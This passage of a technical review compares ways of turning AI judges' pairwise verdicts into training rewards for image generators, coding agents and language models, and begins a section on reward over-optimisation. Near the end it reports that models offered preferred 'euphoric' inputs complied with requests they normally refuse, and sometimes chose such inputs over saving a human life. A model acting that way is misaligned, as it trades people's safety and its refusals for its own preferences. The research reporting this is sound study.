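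*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that plan trips and write research reports. As the policy improves, its answers become more alike, and their scores may all fall between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge repeatedly scored the same answers to one example query, each answer's score varied between rounds about as much as scores varied between answers. The spread within a single round includes this noise, so very little of that spread can have reflected quality.

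GRPO magnifies chance differences in win rates too, so switching to them doesn't remove the problem, but it does change how the values are spaced. If eight images have no ties or cycles, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Suppose seven images have scores spread evenly from 0.800 to 0.801 and the eighth scores 0.810. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.63 from the scores but only 1.53 from win rates, so a quirk that gives one image an unusually high score has less influence under win rates.

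### Four ways to turn comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues compare all 28 pairs in a group of eight and use each image's win rate as its reward.

Comparing every answer with a single reference takes much less compute. *Writing-Zero* (2025) picks the reference at random from the group. An answer gets a positive advantage if it beats the reference and a negative one if it loses, with no further standardisation. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses a similar rule for stories. The reference gets a reward of 0, and every other story gets the score the reward model gives it when comparing it with the reference.

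Comparing eight answers against a reference chosen at random from among them takes only seven comparisons, but the result depends heavily on which answer is chosen. If the reference is the best answer, the other seven all become less likely. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the best answer averages 7/8 over many draws, the second best 5/8, and so on down to −7/8 for the worst. These averages are proportional to the answers' win rates minus one half, so the rule is a noisy estimate of the win-rate reward.

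Zhang and colleagues rank eight answers with a seeded knockout. The policy writes the first answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then samples the other seven. The judge compares each sampled answer with the first one in both orders, scoring both answers each time, and the average scores determine the seeding. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. Answers that reach later rounds rank higher, and average scores break ties between answers that lost in the same round. The rewards run in equal steps from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. The procedure takes 14 comparisons. Seeding reduces the risk that two strong answers meet early, whereas in a random draw the two best of eight answers meet in the first round one time in seven.

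*Tournament-GRPO* instead deals with unlucky draws by running several tournaments. Each one shuffles the answers, pairs them up, gives each winner a point and continues with the winners until one is left, which takes seven comparisons for eight answers. The method then adds up each answer's points and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. In another version, the judge sees four answers at once and picks two to advance, until two are left. This takes only three judge calls per tournament for eight answers, but with a perfect judge, the best and second-best answers would always get the same score because both would advance every time.

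Knockout tournaments also change the advantage each place receives. The table gives the advantages of eight answers when the judge always picks the better one. The knockout figures assume that answers meet in pairs and that the tournament is repeated many times.

| Place | Win rate | Repeated knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.53 | 2.32 |
| 2nd | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 3rd | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 4th | 0.22 | −0.21 |
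| 5th | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| 6th | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| 7th | −1.09 | −0.80 |
| 8th | −1.53 | −0.96 |

In a randomly drawn knockout, the best answer usually finishes far ahead because it is the only one guaranteed three points. Repeated knockouts therefore push the policy harder towards the best answer than win rates do, and they discourage the fourth-best answer. This may partly explain any difference between the policies that the two rewards produce.

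### A new rule or a new judge

Wang and colleagues tested their win-rate reward on a benchmark of 600 prompts, where the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each image contained what the prompt described. FLUX.1-dev scored 61.30 before training, 63.62 after training on UnifiedReward's scores, and 69.46 after training on win rates. But the win rates came from a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images directly.

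To separate the two changes, they also converted UnifiedReward's own scores to win rates, counting the image with the higher score as the winner of each pair. The model trained on these win rates scored 64.32. Switching from scores to win rates therefore accounted for 0.70 of the 5.84-point improvement, and the other 5.14 came with the change of judge. On GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts, the switch to win rates similarly accounted for 0.85 of a 3.25-point gain.

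Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the change of rule the key to stability, because converting the scores to win rates substantially reduced the drift towards dark images. This is plausible, since win rates limit the influence of outlying scores. But the evidence is mostly a comparison of sample images, and the benchmark scores suggest that the new judge improved accuracy much more than the change of rule did.

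In another test, they reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the benchmark score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. However, random errors partly cancel over 28 comparisons, unlike a judge's systematic preferences.

Zhang and colleagues report a much larger gain, but it is harder to interpret. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to plan trips, then had two AI judges compare its plans with those of a closed-source model. The judges preferred the trained model's plans in 41.8% of decided comparisons when the training reward came from knockout tournaments, and in 16.4% when it came from ratings, the same as before reinforcement learning.

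The same judge, Qwen3-Max, supplied both rewards, but it received the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer for the knockouts and only the final answer for the ratings. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges used in the evaluation. The 25-point gap therefore combines the effects of comparing answers, giving the judge more information and training on the preferences of one of the evaluating judges.

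The gap on research reports is larger still, at 64.3% against 25.2%, but these figures leave out failed attempts. The model trained on ratings finished 17 of 100 reports, and the model trained on knockouts finished 99. Finishing more reports is an improvement, but 17 reports are too few to measure quality well. On writing tasks, which involve no tool calls, the model trained on knockouts averaged 80.3 out of 100 across three benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for the model trained on ratings.

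### Tournaments against win rates

Zhang and colleagues also compared five ways of arranging comparisons between eight answers, all with the same detailed judging. Judges preferred the resulting trip plans in 32.9% of decided comparisons when training used all 28 pairs and in 32.5% when it used a seeded knockout. The figure was 30.2% for double elimination with random pairings, 28.3% for a Swiss tournament and 27.8% for comparing every answer with a single reference. The last result fits the concern that a single reference can't separate two answers that both beat it. The 0.4-point difference between all pairs and the seeded knockout is too small to mean much, because each arrangement has only one reported score. The seeded knockout did better on two of the five kinds of trip and worse on the other three.

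*Tournament-GRPO* reports better results from tournaments than from win rates. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches the web and writes long reports. Before training, GPT-4o wrote five to seven grading criteria for each prompt. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then judged groups of eight answers by those criteria.

After two passes through the training data, the model trained with the win-rate reward scored 50.57 on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. The best of five rating methods reached 50.71. The table gives the scores for ten versions of the tournament.

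| Tournaments per group | Two at a time, first pass | Two at a time, second pass | Four at a time, first pass | Four at a time, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The main result is the 55.09 in the last row, about 4.5 points above the win-rate reward. But the same version had the lowest tournament score after the first pass. Four of the ten versions finished below the win-rate reward, and using three tournaments gave the worst second-pass result in both formats. *Tournament-GRPO* suggests that the best design depends on the stage of training, with sharp eliminations helping early and larger groups helping later. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why three tournaments did worse than both two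 and four.

Variation between runs is a simpler explanation, since the paper reports a single training run for each version. The ten second-pass scores average 51.8, which is 1.2 points above the win-rate reward's score, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If all ten versions were equally good and runs varied by that much, the best score would typically be about 4.8 points above the average. The actual best score, 55.09, is only 3.3 points above it.

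The model that judged these policies also supplied the training rewards. As a check, the researchers had a different model, Qwen3-30B, re-score some of the policies from the first pass. Four versions of the two-at-a-time tournament scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for win rates and 33.5 for the best rating method. Bias in the training judge therefore doesn't fully explain the lead over win rates. The order among the tournaments did change, with the three-repeat version falling from first to third and the four-repeat version rising from third to first. The researchers did not re-score the policy that scored 55.09.

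Evaluating the same policies three times changed their scores by only about 0.1, so the evaluation is repeatable. These repeats don't measure how much a policy would change if it were retrained.

On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5 and win rates scored 51.7, so there was no clear difference between them. Both beat every rating method, though the best of those scored 50.6. Tournaments also beat ratings when the researchers used a smaller policy or a different training judge. These results all come from single runs, but they are far more consistent with one another than the results for different numbers of tournaments.

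Some of the improvement over ratings may come from an unrelated part of the reward. Each answer also gets 1 if it follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose seven answers follow the format and have ratings spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.80, and an eighth with a rating of 0.75 doesn't. The seven then get advantages between 0.23 and 0.53, so training makes even the lowest-rated of them more likely. Tournament points and win rates normally cover most or all of the range from 0 to 1, so differences in quality can be about as large as the format reward. The best rating method, GDPO, directly addresses this problem by standardising different rewards separately before combining them. It matched the win-rate reward after two passes.

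Training with three tournaments per group was modestly faster than training with all pairs, taking 68 hours instead of 89 and using 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28. The rating methods averaged 11 hours.

### One judge read in seven ways

Of these experiments, the one by Chang and colleagues was the most carefully repeated. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with one judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and tested seven ways of turning the judge's answers into rewards. Each run lasted 200 updates, and each update used eight images for each of eight prompts.

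They trained 16 models with each reward, using a different random seed each time. The seed sets the order of the prompts and the random noise from which the generator makes images. Runs with the same seed start from the same images, whichever reward they use.

For the evaluation, each trained model generated images for 1,200 prompts, and each image was compared with the one the original model generated from the same noise. The better image was chosen using HPSv2.1, a network that predicts which of two images people will prefer. None of the seven rewards used HPSv2.1. The table's last column gives the lead of Swap-Pair, the paper's own method.

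| Reward | Judge calls per group | Win rate over original model (SD between seeds) | Swap-Pair's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image rated alone | 8 | 56.2% (6.0) | 10.2 (6.2 to 14.2) |
| All eight images in one message | 1 | 55.0% (6.2) | 11.4 (7.3 to 15.5) |
| All eight, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 62.1% (5.5) | 4.3 (0.5 to 8.1) |
| Three shuffled knockouts | 21 | 60.4% (5.7) | 6.0 (2.1 to 9.9) |
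| All pairs in one order | 28 | 62.6% (5.0) | 3.8 (0.2 to 7.5) |
| All pairs in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 63.2% (5.3) | 3.2 (−0.5 to 6.9) |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 66.4% (5.0) | |

During training, Swap-Pair picks the winner of each pair by the summed log-odds and uses each image's win rate as its reward. It does not use the tournament rule that it applies when picking a single best image.

The table compares complete methods, but the numerical spacing of the rewards probably explains little of the difference between them. For ratings and for the two methods that show all eight images together, Chang and colleagues used only each image's rank within the group. Ranks are evenly spaced, as win rates are when there are no ties or cycles, so bunched scores could not have caused the poor result for ratings. More likely, the ratings put similar images in the wrong order. On separate groups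 of images, the rank correlation with HPSv2.1 was 0.33 for ratings, 0.41 for pairs in one order and 0.51 for Swap-Pair. Wang and colleagues similarly found that converting scores to win rates helps much less than getting better comparisons.

Three control runs with random rewards won 42% of prompts on average, so training on noise made the images worse. The model trained on ratings therefore did learn something from them, although its 56.2% win rate looks close to no improvement.

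Chang and colleagues later added eight seeds for five of the rewards and corrected for multiple testing. Swap-Pair's lead held against every method except counting votes from both orders, which it led by 2.6 points with an interval that includes zero (−0.4 to 5.6). Ratings and the single message with all eight images were also too close to tell apart.

The results call for some caution because the researchers made some design choices after seeing early results. They added more seeds after an inconclusive comparison with only four Swap-Pair runs and eight for the single message. They set a stricter threshold for the larger test to account for having already tested the data once, and the result passed easily. They also chose the KL penalty weight after a failed pilot, partly by checking whether the model could learn from HPSv2.1 itself. All seven rewards used the same weight, so this choice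 doesn't obviously favour Swap-Pair.

### How an image earns reward for its index

Asking about each pair in only one order makes an image's reward depend partly on its number. The software numbers the eight images in a group and shows the judge the lower-numbered image first in every pair. Image 1 therefore comes first in all seven of its comparisons, image 4 in four and image 8 in none. Because this judge favours the image it sees first, the average reward was 0.625 for image 1 and 0.376 for image 8. With Swap-Pair, the average was 0.50 for every number.

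In a group with evenly spaced win rates, this adds about 0.38 to image 1's advantage and subtracts the same amount from image 8's, regardless of their quality. An image's number is unrelated to what it shows, so the policy can't learn to make "first" images. The error averages out over many groups, but each update still makes some images more likely and others less likely because of their numbers.

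Showing all eight images in one message may make this error worse. In groups from the pilot runs, an image's reward correlated with its position in the message at 0.44 to 0.48. Averaging over eight orders, which puts every image in every position once, raised the final result from 55.0% to 62.1%.

The evidence that order bias harms training is weaker for pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders and counting votes removed the link between reward and number but improved the result by only 0.6 points. However, counting votes also discards slight preferences that summing the log-odds keeps. Chang and colleagues therefore describe the bias as consistent with the weaker result for one order, but don't claim to have shown that it caused that result.

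### Longer runs, cost and human raters

Eight further runs, covering five of the rewards, continued to 600 updates, and the gaps grew. Swap-Pair reached 74.3%, compared with 69.9% for votes from both orders, 68.1% for pairs in one order and 58.6% for a single message. Its lead over votes was still uncertain, with an interval from −1.2 to 9.9 points. In the Swap-Pair runs, colour saturation stayed close to the original model's, with no sign of the damage that Wang and colleagues had seen with HPSv2.

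Swap-Pair's extra judge calls nearly doubled the time per update, from 43.6 seconds with a single message to 81.2. Generating the images and updating the policy took 41.8 seconds in both cases. In the longer runs, however, 200 Swap-Pair updates reached 67.1% in 4.5 GPU-hours, while 600 single-message updates reached only 58.6% in 7.3. Swap-Pair's advantage over pairs in one order is much smaller. Chang and colleagues estimate that the one-order method would reach about 65.0% in the same 4.5 GPU-hours.

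Five people also compared images from the trained models on 300 new prompts, giving 1,500 judgements for each pair of models. They preferred the Swap-Pair model's images to those from the original model 62.0% of the time, the model trained with a single message 58.6% of the time, and the model trained on pairs in one order 54.6% of the time. They preferred them to images from the model trained on votes from both orders 53.1% of the time, with an interval from 49.4% to 56.9%, so that comparison was also inconclusive. The human study did not include the models trained on ratings or knockouts.

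People's preferences also showed a weakness in the automatic measure. With HPSv2.1 as the evaluator, a model trained directly on HPSv2.1 won 83.6% of prompts, compared with 66.4% for the Swap-Pair model. But when people compared images from the two models, they preferred the Swap-Pair model's 58.1% of the time.

Swap-Pair also led a single message with FLUX.1-dev, by 9.3 points over six seeds. On the judge that Wang and colleagues used, Swap-Pair led their released reward by only 2.2 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.9. Summing log-odds across both orders may therefore help less with some judges than others.

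### How much a single run can mislead

Comparing rewards with one run each is risky because results vary so much between seeds. Over the first three seeds, Swap-Pair led the single message by 1.1 points, but over all 16 it led by 11.4. If results are normally distributed with the standard deviations in the table, one Swap-Pair run would lose to one single-message run about 8% of the time, and to one run that counts votes from both orders about a third of the time. In the pilot, which used a weaker KL penalty, one Swap-Pair run won 78.8% of prompts and another won 17.8%.

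Variation between seeds matters for the comparison that began this line of work, because Wang and colleagues report only one score per reward. Chang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on UnifiedReward's scores and on Wang and colleagues' released win-rate reward, with eight seeds each. Training on the scores averaged 57.4% and training on the win-rate reward averaged 58.5%, which is well within the variation between seeds. These runs didn't reproduce the large gain in the original result, but they don't contradict it, because they used another generator and may have been too short for the scores to do visible damage.

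The claim that tournaments beat win rates also lacks support from repeated runs. With the same judge and only one order per pair, knockouts reached 60.4% and win rates 62.6%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so neither method has a clear lead.

Chang and colleagues also used stored verdicts to test how well repeated knockout tournaments pick the best of eight images. One, three and eight tournaments achieved 48.5%, 50.1% and 52.3% of the possible gain in HPSv2.1 score over a random choice. The ranking improved slightly with more tournaments. This makes it more likely that the erratic scores in *Tournament-GRPO* came from variation between training runs, although long research reports may behave differently from images.

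The repeated runs show that comparing images in pairs can train a better generator than rating them alone or showing them all in one message. Comparing pairs in one order beat the single message by 7.6 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 11.6, and Swap-Pair beat pairs in one order by a smaller but statistically significant margin. For language models, comparisons outperformed ratings in several separate experiments, but none of these studies repeated the training with enough random seeds to measure the size of the advantage. The near-tie between seeded knockouts and all pairs, and the 4.5-point lead of the best tournament over win rates, are both based on one reported score per method.

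## Training experiments that fit a utility scale to each group

Far fewer experiments have trained a policy on Bradley-Terry utilities fitted to each group's verdicts than on win counts or tournament placings, which need no statistical model. The most detailed of them uses Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the method Wu and colleagues developed for their software-repair agents.

### Turning failed repairs into rewards

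For each software task, the agent makes eight attempts. The current policy judges them by comparing attempts with the same test result, and in the main experiments it compares only the failures. Every passing attempt gets a reward of 1, and the comparisons determine how far each failure's reward is above or below 0.

The judge reads records of two attempts. The records keep the agent's actions and trim long tool outputs, but leave out the agent's written reasoning. The judge also sees the reference patch, a correct solution that the agent never sees while working. The judge is instructed to prefer the attempt that made more progress towards the real bug, gathered more useful evidence and failed in a more recoverable way.

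With up to four failures, the judge compares every pair once, in random order. Larger sets use a Swiss tournament that avoids rematches when possible. Eight failures take five rounds, or 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

A Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty then turns the verdicts into utilities, counting a slight preference as one win, a clear one as two and a strong one as three. Wu and colleagues standardise these utilities much as GRPO standardises rewards. Each standardised value *z* then goes through the formula

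$$t = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\tanh\left(\frac{\max(|z| - 0.5,\ 0)}{0.5}\right)$$

Values within half a standard deviation of the mean become zero, so small differences do not affect the reward. The tanh function levels off at 1, which limits the influence of extreme values. The method then centres the values outside the cut-off, divides them by their largest absolute value and multiplies them by 0.15. If eight failures had evenly spaced utilities, their rewards would be 0.150, 0.123, 0.035, 0, 0, −0.035, −0.123 and −0.150.

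A failure therefore cannot get a higher reward than a pass. When the method also ranks the passing attempts, their rewards vary around 1, and the largest adjustments for passes and failures must add up to less than 1.

The cut-off applies to standardised values, so it doesn't filter out groups with no real differences. Unless all the utilities are equal, at least one standardised value is 0.7 or more from zero, so chance differences between eight equally bad attempts will usually produce full-size rewards. If one attempt is far better than the rest, and the others are close enough together to fall inside the cut-off, the best attempt gets no reward for being better, because centring the single remaining value turns it into zero.

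The main runs don't use GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, so the 0.15 limit also limits the size of the update. When all eight attempts fail, the best one has an advantage of 0.17. With the division, its advantage would be about 1.5 in the evenly spaced example. That is more than a passing attempt would get in a group where half passed.

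The comparisons can still make training encourage a failed attempt even when another attempt in the group succeeds. If one attempt passes and seven fail, the pass has an advantage of 1 and the best failure can have an advantage of 0.03. Without the comparisons, every failure in that group would have a negative advantage.

### Gains of a few percentage points

Wu and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They used three benchmarks to compare the method with training on test results alone. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues, SWE-bench-Live Lite has 300, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks for agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training on test results alone, then after training with the extra rewards.

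| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 | 7.1 → 7.9 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 | 6.7 → 8.2 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 | 4.9 → 5.6 |

The method does better in all nine comparisons, but they come from at most three pairs of training runs. Wu and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. The largest gain on SWE-bench Verified, 2.6 points, is about 13 more issues out of 500. On Terminal-Bench, the gains are two to four more successes in 267 attempts.

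The judging made training about 20% longer. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the 14B model scored higher after 270 steps with the method than after 400 steps without it. The agent's behaviour also shifted slightly toward what the judge was instructed to favour. For example, the share of searches that led to an edit rose from 46.5% to 49.4%.

In the control run with random extra rewards, the 14B model solved 30.9% of the issues after 270 steps, compared with 31.0% with test results alone and 33.2% with the full method. The share of issues it solved at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 42.8% with random rewards and rose to 46.6% with the full method. The judge's preferences therefore seem to carry useful information.

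Some of that information may come from the reference patch. The judge sees the patch in every reported variant that uses a judge, while training on test results alone never uses it. The experiment therefore can't show how well a policy could teach itself on tasks for which nobody has written a solution.

Even with the patch, the judge was not very reliable. Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues had a separate model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 of the comparisons. The agreement score was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and random choices would score about 0.5. It fell somewhat toward the end of training. Kimi can also be wrong, so this score doesn't directly measure the judge's accuracy.

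Wu and colleagues briefly tried two alternatives to pairwise comparison. The judge either scored all the attempts with the same outcome together or checked each attempt separately against a list of criteria. Neither produced a clear improvement in preliminary experiments, but the researchers did not tune them, so this is only weak evidence in favour of pairs.

### How little the fit may change

The random-reward control shows that the ranking matters, but it doesn't test whether the Bradley-Terry fit matters. Testing that would require a run that replaced the fitted utilities with win counts from the same verdicts, which Wu and colleagues don't report.

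In some groups, the replacement would not change the final rewards. Suppose four attempts fail, the judge ranks them consistently and every preference has the same strength. With a penalty of λ = 1, the fitted utilities are 0.80, 0.26, −0.26 and −0.80, which standardise to 1.16, 0.38, −0.38 and −1.16. The win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0 standardise to 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. In both cases, the middle two attempts fall inside the cut-off and the final rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't alter these rewards.

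The fit can matter more in larger groups, because a Swiss tournament gives attempts different opponents and the fit adjusts for how good those opponents are. Strength labels can also change the order of the attempts, but a developer could weight each win by its label and add up the wins without fitting a model.

Wu and colleagues tested the later steps that reshape the utilities, a cut-off and a tanh function. The 14B model solved 32.0% of the issues with neither step, 32.6% with the cut-off alone, and 33.2% with both. These differences are smaller than the 1.4-point standard deviation between evaluations of the full method. If they are real, they suggest that the reward worked better when it followed the fitted distances less closely.

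Ranking only the failures worked about as well as ranking passes and failures separately (33.2% and 33.1% of issues solved), while ranking only the passes gave 32.0%. This fits the method's original purpose, which was to learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

### Dividing credit among robots

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much each robot in a team contributes, because the team's reward for success or failure doesn't show this. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images, each robot's camera view and ask which of two robots is contributing more. They ask about every pair in both orders and count a tie as half a win for each robot.

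A Bradley-Terry fit gives robot *i* a strength *v*ᵢ, and the method converts the strengths into shares that add up to one:

$$\psi_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

At each step, the robot gets extra reward in proportion to γψ′ − ψ, where ψ is its current share, ψ′ is its next share and γ is the discount on later rewards. Because the method sets the share to zero at the end of the task, the discounted extra rewards over an episode add up to an amount proportional to minus the starting share, whatever the robot does in between. In theory, the robot therefore can't increase its total reward by learning to impress the judge, but it gets earlier feedback about which actions help.

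Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which robots drop out when their batteries run down and later return. The trained teams succeeded 52% of the time when two robots had to pass through a doorway, 68% when three had to herd sheep, and 46% when four had to collect balls. A variant that asked Gemini to score each robot's contribution from 0 to 1 had lower success rates overall and fluctuated more during training, though it was fairly competitive at collecting balls. Each result averages five training runs, so this comparison is better supported than most single-run results for language models.

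Direct scoring did about as well as comparisons in Overcooked, a cooking game with more explicit goals. The advantage of comparisons may therefore depend on how hard it is to see each robot's contribution.

In the doorway task, any advantage over direct scoring must come from asking for comparisons, not from the Bradley-Terry fit. With only two robots, *v*ᵢ/(*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ) is the model's predicted win rate for robot *i*, and an unpenalised fit reproduces the observed win rate exactly. If one robot wins three quarters of the verdicts, its share is 0.75 with or without the model.

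The fit affects the shares when there are three or more robots. The published fitting formula has no penalty, so if one robot wins every comparison, its share goes to 1 and the others' shares go to 0. A robot that wins every comparison narrowly therefore gets the same share as one that does all the work, unless the software stops early or adds a penalty.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the Bradley-Terry fit with Rank Centrality, which scores each robot by how often it is visited by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. The results were slightly worse. Rank Centrality is another way to estimate Bradley-Terry strengths, so this comparison doesn't show whether simple win counts would have been enough.

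The quality and number of verdicts had clearer effects. Success rates rose when the researchers used a more accurate judge or asked it more questions, and the extra questions helped most with less accurate judges. About 9% of robot triples formed cycles, far fewer than the 25% that random verdicts would produce.

### Discarding the distances

If the distances between utilities are useful, a policy should learn worse when training discards them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, tried discarding the distances between a reward model's scores. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers and the reward model scores them. GRPO standardises these scores, whereas GOPO keeps only their order. It gives the best answer an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between.

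The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and general chat. When GPT-5 compared answers from the two methods at the end of training, it chose GOPO's over GRPO's between 49% and 59% of the time, averaging 54% across models, tasks and sampling temperatures. GOPO also matched GRPO's best reward on new prompts in about half the training steps. When GPT-5 compared those earlier GOPO policies with the final GRPO policies, it chose each about equally often.

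GOPO's faster learning may come partly from larger updates. For eight answers, its advantages have a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1 for GRPO. Choi and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that this makes the gradient noisier, and they found that GOPO's policies moved away from the reference model faster. Some optimisers adjust for the overall size of the gradient, but larger advantages still weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 would separate the effect of their spacing from that of their size, but Choi and colleagues report no such run.

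Even so, these results show no sign that discarding the distances made the policies worse. One likely reason is that ranks, like win rates, limit the effect of an unusual score.

The experiment is weaker evidence about distances fitted to each group, which have different sources of error and are often nearly equal already. If a judge ranks eight answers consistently, GOPO's advantages are 1.31 times those computed from win rates.

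### Learning to score one answer at a time

With IRPM, Song and colleagues avoid new comparisons during policy training by using a judge that scores each answer alone. To train the judge, they take each pair in existing preference data and have it write four evaluations of the chosen answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score. An evaluation of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is high compared with the rejected answer's scores, and an evaluation of the rejected answer earns one if its score is low compared with the chosen answer's scores. They then train the judge on these rewards with GRPO.

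Song and colleagues tried five reward formulas. The one closest to Bradley-Terry applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores and averages the result over the four opposing scores. Training with this reward collapsed, while the other four improved the judge. The most successful formula gives a reward of 1 when an evaluation's score is on the correct side of the other answer's average score by a required margin, and −1 otherwise.

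The logistic reward can train the judge to give more extreme scores even when it already ranks the answers correctly. Suppose the judge scores a pair of answers four times, giving the rejected answer 2 each time and the chosen answer 7, 8, 9 and 10. The logistic rewards are all between 0.993 and 1.000, but GRPO magnifies those tiny differences into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, which favor the higher scores. With the simpler reward and a margin of less than 5, all four evaluations get 1, so their advantages are zero.

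This collapse happened while training a judge rather than a policy that writes answers, and the logistic reward did not involve fitting utilities to verdicts. It still shows that a formula suited to describing preferences can be a poor reward, especially when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge, which scores each answer separately, averaged 77.1% on two tests of judging. A judge that reads two answers together averaged 77.7%, and a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size as IRPM averaged 71.6%. All three learned from the same filtered set of human preferences. Scoring answers separately therefore lost little accuracy here, but the IRPM judge gave tied scores to 8.2% of the pairs in the wider set of tests. Averaging eight evaluations of each answer cut the share of ties to 0.47%.

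Song and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. Averaging four evaluations per answer raised it to 56.6%. This was higher than with any of the three other reward models tested, two of which compare answers in pairs. Those reward models were also trained on different data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scoring answers separately.

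The savings in computation are clearer. IRPM needed eight evaluations per prompt, while one of the pairwise methods needed 32 comparisons. Judging took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with the other pairwise judge. The IRPM judge took 22 hours longer to train, but it saved 61 hours in training the policy.

### Measured preferences and optimised inputs

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model to language models' choices between outcomes, and they also retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to change its preferences. For the retraining, they simulated a citizens' assembly in which language models played citizens with profiles sampled from US Census data. They recorded what share of the assembly preferred each outcome in a question, then used supervised learning to train the model to give the two answers in the same proportions. They did not use the fitted utilities as rewards.

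After retraining, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its measured political bias fell. In open-ended questions, the share of choices that matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the retrained model still largely acts on its utilities, but most of its choices did not match the highest-utility outcome before or after retraining. The experiment shows that training directly on choice shares can change a model's stated preferences, but it provides no evidence about using Thurstone utilities as rewards.

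In *AI Wellbeing*, a later project from the Center for AI Safety, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) optimise a model's inputs instead of its parameters. They look for text and images that the model prefers as strongly as possible, which they call euphorics. They produce the text with reinforcement learning and the images by adjusting pixels with gradient descent. The images look like noise to people. The Center for AI Safety states that the training signal "comes only from forced-choice preferences" and does not describe a fitted utility as the reward.

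Another description suggests a reward based directly on choices. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a task in which a model must reproduce Ren, Li and colleagues' method in reverse, searching for text that another model strongly dislikes. The reward comes from comparing each candidate text with a few reference items, which is close to a win rate against fixed opponents. But this isn't the researchers' own account of their procedure.

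Although the euphorics were optimised using only models' choices, they also made models report higher wellbeing and respond in a more positive tone. Ren, Li and colleagues see this as evidence that the different measures reflect something in common. In some contrived comparisons, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. Fortune (2026) reports that models promised more euphorics also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. An input that models choose in nearly every comparison can therefore have undesirable effects on their behaviour.

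### Testing a fitted scale against win counts

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of fitting a scale instead of counting wins. A direct test would train two sets of policies, one on fitted utilities and one on win counts, with the same judge, comparison schedule and reward range. The schedule would need to give answers different opponents, because the two methods produce the same ranking when every pair is compared equally often.

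Measuring a small difference this way would take a lot of computing time. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with image generators, results for the better methods had a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability would take about 390 independent runs per method. Using the same random seeds for both methods could reduce this number, but one of Wu and colleagues' runs took six to eight days on at least 64 GPUs.

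Researchers could first compute both kinds of reward from stored verdicts and see how often they differ. If the rewards were almost always the same, as in the example with four failed repairs, training could show little benefit from the fit. If the rewards often differed, researchers could use an independent measure of quality to check which ranking was more accurate before training.

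## What happens when optimisation continues: known-reward experiments and deployed models

Image generators trained with Swap-Pair kept improving between 200 and 600 updates, but the runs stopped while quality was still rising, so they don't show whether further training would reduce it. Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because every stage of training needs new judgements, so researchers often use a known reward instead.

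### A known reward in place of people

In the usual design, a large reward model supplies the known reward, called the *gold* reward. Researchers use it to label the better answer in many pairs, then train a smaller reward model on those labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. They train the policy on the smaller model's scores, called the *proxy* reward, and track both rewards during training.

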